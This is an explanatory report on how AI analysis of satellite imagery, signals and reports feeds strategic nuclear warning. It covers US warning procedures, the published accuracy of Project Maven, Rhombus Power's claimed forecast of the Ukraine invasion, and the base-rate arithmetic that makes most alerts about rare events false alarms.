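# Vetting AI Analysis of Intelligence Data Before Nuclear Launch Decisions

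## How warning reaches a leader before a nuclear launch decision

Nuclear-armed states watch constantly for attack. Their satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, their radars track objects coming over the horizon, and their intelligence agencies search photographs, intercepted communications and informants' reports for signs that a rival is preparing to strike. Staffs turn these findings into an assessment for whoever can order the use of nuclear weapons, which in the United States means the president alone. Intelligence agencies and nuclear commands now want artificial intelligence (AI) to do part of the searching, because they collect more data than their staffs can read. Vetting is the set of checks that an AI system and each of its outputs must pass before the output may inform a leader. The American warning system is the best documented, though large parts of it remain secret.

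### Strategic and tactical warning

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, staffs and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, NC3 collects information on threats, carries it to the president along with advice on how to respond, and then carries the president's decision to the forces. NC3 is a collection of systems that nobody designed as a single whole. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, most of which also serve conventional forces.

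US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, defined strategic warning in a 2011 instruction as "a notification that enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent". *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes this definition from the partly redacted instruction, which STRATCOM may since have replaced. Strategic warning would probably come from intelligence and could arrive minutes, hours, days or longer before hostilities begin. Tactical warning is notice, usually from satellites and radars, that an attack has already begun.

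People in the field do not use the two terms consistently. Herb Lin, one of Hayes's reviewers, points out that "imminent" could mean that a missile is already in flight, which leaves minutes or tens of minutes, or that an attack is judged to be near on mostly non-technical grounds, which leaves hours or days. Saltini and colleagues classify radars and satellites as strategic warning. So when an official promises that AI will improve "strategic warning", it is worth finding out which kind of warning the official means.

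With days of notice, leaders can raise alert levels, send more submarines to sea and move bombers away from their bases. They can also start working out their options before they have only minutes to decide. For that reason, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Pentagon, recommended better "pre-tactical warning" from indicators of an adversary's preparations. Once an adversary's missiles are in the air, leaders have fewer choices. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in fixed silos cannot move, so the president must either fire them or accept that some may not survive.

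### From sensor to president

The STRATCOM instruction divides missile warning into three steps. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using information such as the event's location and direction to work out whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres.

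Each step involves a tradeoff between performing the task and avoiding false reports. STRATCOM concedes in the instruction that it can adjust this tradeoff but can never eliminate false reports. The balance depends on the type of missile. Regional commanders, who face short-range missiles and have little time to take cover, accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For strategic missile warning, STRATCOM allows "little room for error".

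People then check what the sensors have reported. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation, validates and assesses any apparent attack on the continent. Chambers and colleagues describe three safeguards against false alarms:

- Analysts interpret the warning data and consider whether an attack makes sense in the current international situation.
- Two independent sources that work on different physical principles must confirm the event before staff treat it as a viable threat.
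- Officials hold a conference to assemble the evidence into one assessment.

If the threat still stands, the president joins an emergency conference. There, according to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, describe the attack and explain the options.

Few alarms reach a leader. According to 1980s figures reproduced by Hayes, routine missile display conferences had more than doubled since the late 1970s, and conferences to evaluate a possible threat had quadrupled. Only six events led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference. In peacetime, operators at regional warning units must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis the site commander may relax this check and let them release it with one.

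Published figures exist for most of the time this takes, though many of them are old:

- A missile from Russia needs around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine closer to shore might need half that. The Council on Foreign Relations also gives roughly thirty minutes for the ICBM.
- Cold War infrared satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, by the account of the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The ballistic missile warning radars that came before them gave about fifteen.
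- On 9 November 1979 NORAD took eight minutes from the first display of missiles to reach its assessment, as National Security Archive documents show. The missiles belonged to a test scenario loaded into the warning system, and according to Chambers and colleagues staff recognised this and every other past false warning before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use.
- Another National Security Archive document, on Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands one 14 March, records a threat assessment conference that ended after five minutes, when staff had established that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, inside the Soviet Union.
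- The president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose, on the estimate of some analysts whom the Congressional Research Service cites.
- After a launch decision, Minuteman ICBMs would reach high altitude in "about seven minutes", according to a 1975 RAND report that the National Security Archive (2019) published.

The ten-minute estimate might come from taking 25 minutes of satellite warning and subtracting eight for assessment and seven for launching the missiles. The remaining ten minutes also have to cover finding the president, connecting the advisers and briefing everyone. For a submarine's missile with a 15-minute flight, the same subtraction leaves no time. This is only a rough calculation, because the inputs are mostly from the 1970s and the real steps overlap.

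It also applies only to a large attack that the president wants to answer before it lands. The president could take longer after a smaller strike, or if submarines were safely at sea. However, Chambers and colleagues warn that current sensors may not detect advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons promptly, which would leave less time to decide.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The idea is nearly as old as the ICBM. National Security Archive records show that in 1959 the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner observed that early detection could give the United States time to fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history called a "fire on warning doctrine" the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. A critic inside the Carter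 administration argued that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but that policy should not require such a quick decision. The National Security Archive published both the history and the critic's document.

The United States has kept the option of launching its missiles before incoming warheads land, but according to Chambers and colleagues, successive administrations have also had a policy of not relying on it. They want to preserve it because an attacker who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to attack. Critics answer that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within the half hour would have started a nuclear war. They argue that removing the option would force the president to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can wait anyway,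 and is unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a compromise, "decide under attack", in which the president would decide at once to retaliate but order the military to carry out the strike later.

Much of this dispute is about how believable a false alarm would be. Chambers and colleagues rate the chance of a massive launch when no attack is under way as extremely low, partly because staff weigh every alarm against the international situation. They distrust an alarm on a quiet day because an attack would make little political sense. But this safeguard also lets intelligence influence the launch decision, including analysis from an AI system with no connection to the missile-warning network. If analysts relying on such a system have spent the week telling leaders that a rival is preparing to strike, a sensor fault that would have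 looked absurd a month earlier now looks like confirmation.

### Why two kinds of sensor

The two-source rule, which specialists call dual phenomenology, usually pairs infrared satellites with ground radars. The satellites detect hot exhaust plumes, while the radars detect solid objects in flight by the radio waves they reflect. The two can fail for different reasons. Infrared sensors also pick up the afterburners of jet aircraft, and solar glare can hide or imitate a launch. According to a National Security Archive history, a radar in Greenland generated a false warning in 1960 after picking up echoes from the moon. The Archive also reports that on 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile, and officials convened a threat assessment conference. Checking one type of sensor against the other can expose such errors, because the moon has no exhaust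 plume and solar glare does not produce a radar echo from a missile's path.

Some invented numbers show how much this can help. If each kind of sensor gave a false launch signal on one day in a thousand, and the causes were unrelated, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days:

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The rule that an attack must be confirmed by sensors working on different physical principles protects against false alarms only if the sensors' errors have unrelated causes. Two infrared satellites that view one plume from different angles can locate it better than one can, but they do not meet the rule because they work on the same principle. A computer that handles both feeds is also a shared weak point. Chambers and colleagues recount that in 1980 a faulty chip made the warning system display a Soviet attack. Independent sensors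 protect against a fault like that only if somebody checks each sensor's own data. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to merge sensor feeds so that staff can confirm threats faster and see fewer false alarms. That may work, but the model would be another shared weak point, so a sensible design would keep each feed visible separately.

Confirming a warning also takes time. Historically, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and radars about 15, so waiting for the radar could use up 10 to 15 minutes of a missile's half-hour flight.

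An equivalent rule for strategic warning is hard to define. A launch has a known physical signature, but preparation for one may consist of trucks leaving a garrison, a change in radio traffic and a cancelled holiday. Each of these has innocent explanations, and an adversary can stage all of them at once.

### The data behind strategic warning

*NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) lists the traditional kinds of intelligence. Human intelligence comes from people, signals intelligence from intercepted communications and other emissions, and geospatial intelligence from imagery and mapping. Measurement and signature intelligence uses physical traces such as heat, sound or radiation. Open-source intelligence uses material anyone can obtain, such as news reports and commercial data.

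Agencies often measure such holdings in petabytes. A petabyte is 10^15 bytes, or a million images of one gigabyte each. An analyst who spent one minute on each image would need about eight years of full-time work to get through one petabyte.

Besides handling the volume of data, an analyst has to know what is normal to recognise a meaningful change. Chambers and colleagues write that during the Cold War, watch staffs followed the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day, which gave them context before any missile launch. They found that by 2019 the US government was paying less attention to this work. Commanders now hope that software can make up for some of that lost attention.

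### What commanders want from AI

Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in an October 2024 speech, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024), that AI would process vast amounts of data and allow better-informed, faster decisions, but that people "must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." He said STRATCOM was already developing AI-enabled decision-support tools, with humans in charge. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) also reported his view that AI could give leaders more "decision space", though how much they gain depends on what they do with the warning.

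Cotton acknowledged that incompatible data formats and slow security approvals kept his staff from using all their sources, and he warned that leaders could receive contradictory data. He asked for research into cascading effects between AI models, unexpected behaviour, and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Indirect integration fits the intelligence route described above, in which a model well outside NC3 can influence a nuclear decision.

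His successor, Adm. Richard Correll, went further on warning when he addressed the same conference series in August 2026. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports him saying that AI could help spot patterns leaders had missed and flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, giving the intelligence community more time to warn leaders. He also said that AI would not replace humans in key decisions. He admitted that the United States was not yet where it needed to be and that agencies still kept intelligence data in separate stores. The coverage gives no test results showing that AI would flag changes before human analysts, so the claim is only an expectation.

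Correll also warned that adversaries could use frontier AI to produce convincing disinformation at scale, or to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). In remarks published in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026), he said the military must protect the integrity of the information behind its decisions, which implies that he expects opponents to tamper with the data he wants AI to read.

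Analysts disagree about how far AI has been integrated into nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that this integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. In 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI was already under way. They based this partly on OpenAI and Anthropic having begun work with US nuclear laboratories, but those laboratories do not run the warning chain, so this is weak evidence about warning. Saltini and colleagues also acknowledge that they inferred many uses from public documents.

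Scharre and Depp's judgement is the better guide to priorities, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Intelligence analysis is one of the Pentagon's priority uses of AI, and strategic warning comes mostly from intelligence.

No public document in this record shows whether an AI model now processes missile-warning data, or whether a model's output has ever contributed to a strategic warning that reached a president. The error rates of any such system are also unknown. Public information about the older warning systems is also incomplete. STRATCOM redacted the ten measures it uses to judge its regional warning system, and Hayes found no current public count of the events its staffs detect and dismiss each day.

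## How AI finds patterns in imagery, signals and reports

Most public evidence about AI analysis of intelligence data comes from the search for military targets, because governments keep nuclear warning more secret. The main American programme is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the programme from Maven Smart System, though news reports often confuse the two. The programme as a whole includes models that recognise objects in images, while Maven Smart System is a software platform, built mainly by the company Palantir, that displays the models' results alongside other data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the image models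 in 2022.

Every US combatant command uses Maven to analyse intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). That includes STRATCOM, but it does not establish that Maven contributes to nuclear warning. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, lists homeland defence and space among the commands Maven supports, but not strategic forces.

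An invented case can show how such software works. A country keeps twelve mobile missile launchers at a garrison, and one night six of them drive out. A radar satellite passes over at 02:00 and 05:00. A listening station picks up a burst of radio traffic at 03:30. At noon an intelligence officer files a written report from an informant who says the brigade has cancelled its drivers' leave.

### From raw files to a searchable record

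These items arrive in forms that no single program can compare. The radar image is a grid of echo strengths, the intercept is a recording with a frequency and a compass bearing, and the report is text in a foreign language. Software converts the formats, attaches a time and a position to each item, translates the text and extracts names and places. It then indexes everything so that an analyst can search for all items from the past day within 50 kilometres of the garrison.

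This clerical step may save more time than the more sophisticated ones. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. This is one person's estimate, quoted by CSIS from a March 2026 interview, but the number of separate sources makes it plausible. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed 179 sources into Maven Smart System. NORAD has a comparable tool called Pathfinder. It merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which previously stayed in separate systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025). NGA alone kept more than 290 petabytes in cloud storage, its director at the time said in a 2025 speech (Whitworth, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

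Mistakes at this stage are mundane and hard to notice later. If the listening station logs local time and the satellite logs universal time, the radio burst may appear to come hours before the launchers moved. A translation program may confuse two villages with the same name. Two agencies may forward the same informant's report, which then appears in the index as reports from two informants. Reviewers can check for these mistakes using each item's provenance, a record of where it came from and what software did to it, with the original file attached.

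### Finding vehicles in a radar image

Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, but the images look little like photographs. A large metal vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points that changes with the viewing angle.

Developers train a detection model on many images in which people have marked the objects of interest. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the marks. For a new image, the model produces boxes, each with a label such as "launcher" and a score between 0 and 1. Operators choose a threshold and see only the boxes that score above it.

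Suppose the model draws five boxes labelled "launcher" on the 02:00 image. Four are correct and one is a fuel tanker. The model also misses two launchers parked under trees. Its sensitivity, the share of real launchers it flags, is four out of six, or 67 percent. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is four out of five, or 80 percent. Lowering the threshold might catch the launchers under the trees, but it would probably also flag more tankers. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80 percent chance that the box is right only if someone has checked that about 80 percent of boxes with that score are right. This match between stated probability and actual frequency is called calibration.

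Training data are a bottleneck. One algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Few rare launchers will have appeared in that many. Drawing on her time as NGA's director for analysis, Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. In the garrison case, those would be images of tankers marked "not a launcher". She adds that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the imagery they need to retrain their models.

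Published accuracy figures for Maven are scattered and mostly old:

- In its first deployment, in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, Kraus reports from Manson's book. During one raid, though, an algorithm noticed a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.
- Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle and not dusty ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*.
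- Press accounts of tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave Maven about 60 percent correct identifications, against 84 percent for human analysts.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* is more positive, listing among Maven's achievements models whose accuracy can "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Models have improved since Somalia, so the claim may be true for some objects and kinds of image. But the agency gives no test set or error rate for it, and "success rate" in the older figures could mean either sensitivity or precision.

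NGA has also begun to accredit models against its own criteria. Whitworth announced the first two accreditations in May 2025, one for a model that Maven uses. A further campaign for image models ran until 21 July 2026, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). Accreditation means a model met the agency's standard, but outsiders cannot tell from it how often the model would miss a launcher.

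Missed launchers are harder to catch than false ones. Analysts using Maven Smart System review the labels that models propose, so they would probably reject the tanker, but they have no label to review when the model misses a launcher. This is a problem for Pierson's main recommendation, to make machine detection the default and have analysts justify any manual scanning. She is right that no workforce could look at everything, so a reasonable compromise would be for analysts to search a random sample of the images in which the model found nothing and count what it missed.

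### Deciding whether two sightings are one launcher

At 05:00 the satellite takes its second image, and the model again draws five boxes, some distance down the road. Software must then match each box to a vehicle from the earlier image. It first rules out pairings that would require a vehicle to have travelled too far. A launcher with a top speed of 40 kilometres an hour can be at most 120 kilometres away after three hours. The software then compares length, shape and direction of travel, gives each remaining pairing a mismatch score, and searches for the set of pairings with the lowest total. Five vehicles can be matched to five boxes in 120 ways (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and in more ways if some vehicles may have turned off or joined.

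The result is a set of tracks, each a history of where one vehicle has been. Two listening stations each take a bearing on the radio burst, and the bearings cross in an area perhaps several kilometres wide. If a track passes through that area at 03:30, the software links the burst to that track.

If the software fails to match any of the vehicles, the record will show ten launchers on the road, almost the whole brigade, when only six have left. If it swaps two vehicles, the count is still right but their histories are wrong, and a launcher that went to a repair depot may appear to have gone to a firing position. Shorter gaps between images make both errors much less likely, because after ten minutes the same launcher could be no more than about seven kilometres away. Where the gap is long, the software can at least keep all the plausible pairings and report "between five and ten launchers".

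Public demonstrations usually involve objects that are easier to track than missile launchers. Pierson describes software that followed a container ship already under suspicion, using one sensor's detection to direct another sensor. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position, but missile launchers do not, and their crews try to hide them.

Linking written records can also be valuable, even without advanced AI. When US forces in Afghanistan adopted Palantir's data software in 2011, they learned that they had raided one location at least 20 times, according to Kraus.

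### Learning what is normal

Launchers leave their garrisons for training, repairs and inspections. To tell whether this departure is unusual, software needs a history of earlier nights. The simplest method takes the average number of launchers seen outside, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the number usually varies. It then scores tonight's count, x. If the average is two and the standard deviation is one, five launchers give

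$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{5-2}{1} = 3$$

An operator might set an alert for when z exceeds 2.5. More complex models learn weekly and seasonal patterns, or predict the next observation and score how far the actual one differs from the prediction. All of these methods produce a list of places and times ranked by how unusual they are.

The score measures only how unusual activity is, not whether it is hostile, so a flood warning at the garrison would produce the same score as preparation for war. The baseline can also be wrong. If satellites rarely looked at night in earlier months, ordinary night exercises will seem new. If the brigade sends out slightly more launchers each month and the software keeps updating its average, a slow build-up will look normal. Analysts can catch some of these errors by comparing the alert with the same week in earlier years and with known exercise schedules,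 but only if the software displays the history behind the score.

Whitworth said in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) that Maven mainly searched for specified objects. He said its "next chapter" would be finding anomalies, such as a truck in an unexpected place or a weapons facility that suddenly became very busy or very quiet, and that this would require new models. Pierson, writing less than a year later, calls change detection proven and the technology mature.

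Comparing two images and reporting that six trucks have appeared is routine, but judging whether six trucks are abnormal at that site in that month takes years of consistent records. In April 2024, NGA's director of innovation, Mark Munsell, said that the US government had modelled and labelled only about 3 percent of the planet (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). Missile garrisons are presumably better covered than the average stretch of land, but the places to which launchers disperse may not be.

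Text can have a baseline too. Conflict Forecast, an academic project that sorts news articles by subject, registered a surge of military discussion in Russian media in April 2023. Tollast (2023) reports in *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* that one of the project's researchers thought this might have signalled the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny two months later. Russia was already fighting a major war, so the surge would have fitted many other events equally well. Tollast also notes that forecasters have become much better at predicting where conflict will break out than when, but a leader deciding whether to disperse bombers tonight needs to know the timing.

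### Putting the sources together

The software now has tracks of launchers on the road, an unusual count, a radio burst in the same area and a report of cancelled leave. It can place them all on one map for an analyst to weigh, or apply a written rule, such as raising an alert if launcher movement and unusual radio traffic occur within 20 kilometres and six hours of each other. A model trained on past cases can instead combine them into a single score. Large language models, which process and generate text, can also read the detections and draft an assessment. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at NGA, told Manson that such models can process thousands of detections and find patterns across time.

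Palantir's MetaConstellation shows how a company may combine these methods. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write that it takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' broadcasts and social media. Image models find objects, language software searches the text for people, places and intentions, and users write the rules that trigger an alert. Much of this description comes from Palantir itself, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

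When a written rule triggers an alert, an analyst can see which condition set it off. A trained model may pick up combinations that nobody thought to write down, but it is harder to tell why it produced a given result. Mishra and Reiner write that missile early-warning systems use rule-based programs to identify launches, and that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. Strategic warning has moved further from that preference than missile early warning has, because it increasingly draws on image models that learn from examples.

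When software combines sources, the easiest mistake is to count one piece of evidence twice. The informant may have heard about the cancelled leave from someone who had seen satellite pictures of the convoy online. The image and the report would then share an origin and lack the independence that the two-source rule for missile warning requires.

Errors from earlier steps also affect later ones. In the garrison case, the alert depended on a count of five launchers, one of which was a tanker. Counting only the four launchers the model correctly found would have given a z of 2 and no alert, while counting all six that had left would have given a z of 4. The alert was justified, but it was raised only because a false detection partly made up for two missed ones, and a leader who saw "five launchers, highly unusual" would have no way of knowing this. Pierson acknowledges that intelligence agencies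 lack clear doctrine for how a machine's confidence and errors should carry into finished analysis.

Whitworth told Defense One that analysts always look for corroboration before briefing a commander or the president on a potential threat. In the garrison case, this helps only if the analyst can open the image and find the tanker.

### What Maven's published figures measure

Most of the recent official figures are about speed and workload. Several come from *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026), testimony to Congress by NGA's deputy director.

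| Published figure | Who reported it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent shorter delay | Whitworth, May 2025 | Time taken to run the models, over one year |
| 80 percent shorter delay | Whitworth, in Defense One, May 2025 | Time from an object's appearance to its detection as a potential target |
| Up to 80 percent less time "in some cases" | Markham, March 2026, relaying reports from commands | Time to detect an object of interest |
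| About 30 percent of basic analytic work | Markham, March 2026 | Work done by change-detection, feature-extraction and pattern-recognition tools |
| Hours cut to minutes | Whitworth, May 2025 | Time from sensing to attack, for one targeting cell in one exercise |
| About 20 staff matching more than 2,000 | CSIS, quoting an assessment of 2023–24 exercises | An 18th Airborne Corps targeting cell, compared with one from the Iraq war |

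The three 80 percent figures may describe the same improvement, but their definitions differ enough to change how much time is saved. If the satellite's image takes an hour to reach the ground, the model needs ten minutes to process it and an analyst needs another 20 to confirm the result, warning arrives 90 minutes after the launchers appear. An 80 percent cut saves eight minutes if it applies only to the model's processing time, but 72 minutes if it applies to the whole 90.

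The staffing comparison also needs some caution. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System with technology companies in the same exercise series. Its soldiers were therefore unusually practised users, and they were using the system in an exercise rather than a war.

Wartime figures show that Maven can handle a large volume of work. The corps used it to help pass up to 267 possible targets to Ukraine in one day, according to Kraus. CSIS reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Neither figure shows how many targets were wrongly identified.

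For strategic warning, AI may help more by searching every image than by speeding up analysis after an image arrives. If the garrison's picture would otherwise have sat unopened for a week, a model that searches every picture could bring the warning forward by days. NGA could test this by comparing the time of the first machine alert with the time of the analysts' first report for past military movements. It would also have to count the false alerts from the same period, because a system that raised alerts constantly would always be ahead of the analysts. None of the figures in the table comes from such a comparison.

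### Rhombus Power's forecast of the invasion of Ukraine

Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, claims it used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80 percent certainty, according to Bajak's Associated Press report. The work was for an unnamed US government client, and the report cites no independent check. Rhombus says its system draws on more than 5,000 streams of open data in 250 languages, including news, satellite images and data from the internet.

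Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, described the method to Tollast. In late 2021 the company's Guardian platform picked out strategically important places with unusual activity. It then searched open sources for key individuals there and examined local purchases. Roy said the results, once people had interpreted them "in context", suggested preparation for a long stay. The sequence was the same as in the garrison case, with a person making the final judgement, so it is unclear how much the software contributed to the 80 percent.

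The claim could be true. Many experts expected Russia not to launch a full invasion, and French defence intelligence reportedly thought until the last moment that Russia was bluffing. If Rhombus told its client otherwise in October 2021, it did better than they did. But US and British intelligence, using secret sources, also warned of the invasion well in advance, and a fair comparison would need the dates and wording of each warning. Taipei Times (2026) reports that, even with hindsight, the CIA never established for certain when Vladimir Putin decided to invade.

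One correct forecast cannot show that a system is accurate. If a system gave each of ten crises an 80 percent chance of war and only one ended in war, its owner could truthfully advertise that success, although a calibrated system would have been right about eight times. The most useful missing evidence is Guardian's output from spring 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine and then announced their withdrawal. A high probability of invasion then would count as a false alarm, and a low one would make the later forecast more impressive.

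The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Rhombus says another of its products, Ambient, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were accurate. That rate shows little about how well Ambient provides warning, because it isn't split into misses and false alarms. A prediction that a country will not launch a missile tomorrow is usually correct but rarely useful, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 25,000 were like that.

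The company also says that it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. Its officials told Politico that it had helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. Gradient Consulting's *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks*, a page by an adviser to Rhombus, credits the company with building Raven Sentry, a US military tool for predicting where insurgents would attack in Afghanistan. These uses are closer to nuclear warning than most of Maven's work, and launches and attacks happen often enough to score predictions of them. A dated list of every alert, including those not followed by the predicted event, would let an outsider judge their accuracy.

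MizarVision, a Chinese company that applies AI to satellite images and to flight and ship data, says it tracked the American build-up "months in advance" of the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But the operation caught Beijing by surprise, so analysts who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer suspected that such capabilities were overstated (*Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*).

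## Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

How much to believe an alert depends on both the system's error rates and how often the event occurs.

Suppose software searches a million satellite images for missile launchers on the road, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, meaning that it wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless images. It produces about 1,000 false alerts. The software's sensitivity doesn't affect this number, because sensitivity concerns only the images that contain launchers. If ten images contain launchers and the software flags them all, staff receive about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1 percent are correct. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) works through nearly the same numbers for astronomers searching for extraterrestrial signals.

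The base rate is the share of examined cases in which the event occurs, here ten in a million. When it is this low, reducing false positives improves precision, the share of alarms that are real, much more than catching more of the real cases does. Raising the sensitivity from 50 to 100 percent would raise precision only from 0.5 to 1 percent, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would then raise it from 1 to 9 percent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) reaches the same conclusion about software that looks for hackers, finding that the false-alarm rate limits its usefulness.

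### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an event after new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 10,000 equals odds of 1 to 9,999.

Let A mean that a rival is preparing an attack and E mean that a system has raised an alert. The probability of both together is P(A) × P(E|A), where P(E|A) is the probability of an alert if preparations are under way. It is also P(E) × P(A|E). Setting the two equal, doing the same for "not A" and dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

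$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\text{not }A\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid\text{not }A)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after the alert. The first term on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the alert. The last term is the likelihood ratio, the system's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. It measures how many times more likely the system is to alert when there is something to find than when there is not.

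The CIA was interested in this rule decades ago. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, an agency paper, describes strategic warning as a natural use for it, because the analyst is weighing imminent attack against no imminent attack.

Here is an example in which every number is an assumption. The chance that a rival is preparing an attack in a given week is 1 in 10,000. A system that analyses images has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so its likelihood ratio is 99. After one alert the odds are

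$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 99=\frac{1}{101}$$

which is a probability of about 1 percent. Put another way, 10,000 weeks is about 192 years, and in that time the system would raise roughly 100 false alerts and one true one.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges the rule to calculate how large a likelihood ratio a system needs for its alerts to reach a given precision. The paper is about predicting violent crime in courts, where Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios of about 2 to 6. The bottom row of the table applies his formula to the assumed base rate for attack preparations.

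| Base rate | Ratio needed for half of alerts to be correct | Ratio needed for 90 percent to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 81 |
| 1 percent | 99 | 891 |
| 0.01 percent | 9,999 | 89,991 |

The prior is the weakest input. No nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a base rate. Analysts have to estimate it, and the result depends heavily on their estimate. If they put the chance of preparations at 1 in 100 during a crisis, the same single alert raises it to 50 percent. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, CIA analysts who tried the method on real problems reported reservations about how far it applied and described their Middle East study as the least satisfying.

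### What a second alert adds

Now suppose a separate radio-monitoring system with the same error rates also raises an alert. How much this second alert adds to the evidence depends on how often the radio system gives a false alarm in weeks when the image system has already given one.

| Relation between the false alarms | Chance of a false radio alert, given a false image alert | Likelihood ratio of the radio alert | Probability of preparations after both alerts |
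|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 percent | 99 | About 50 percent |
| 10 percent of false image alerts also trigger the radio system | 10.9 percent | 9.1 | About 8 percent |
| The radio system only repeats the image system's result | 100 percent | 1 | About 1 percent |

The 10.9 percent consists of the 10 percent with a shared cause and the usual 1 percent of the remaining 90 percent. So even a 10 percent overlap removes most of the benefit of a second source. Two-sensor confirmation of a missile launch depends on the same arithmetic, but errors in strategic warning are less likely to be unrelated. For example, a large exercise moves launchers and increases radio traffic at the same time, and it is probably one of the most common harmless explanations for either alert.

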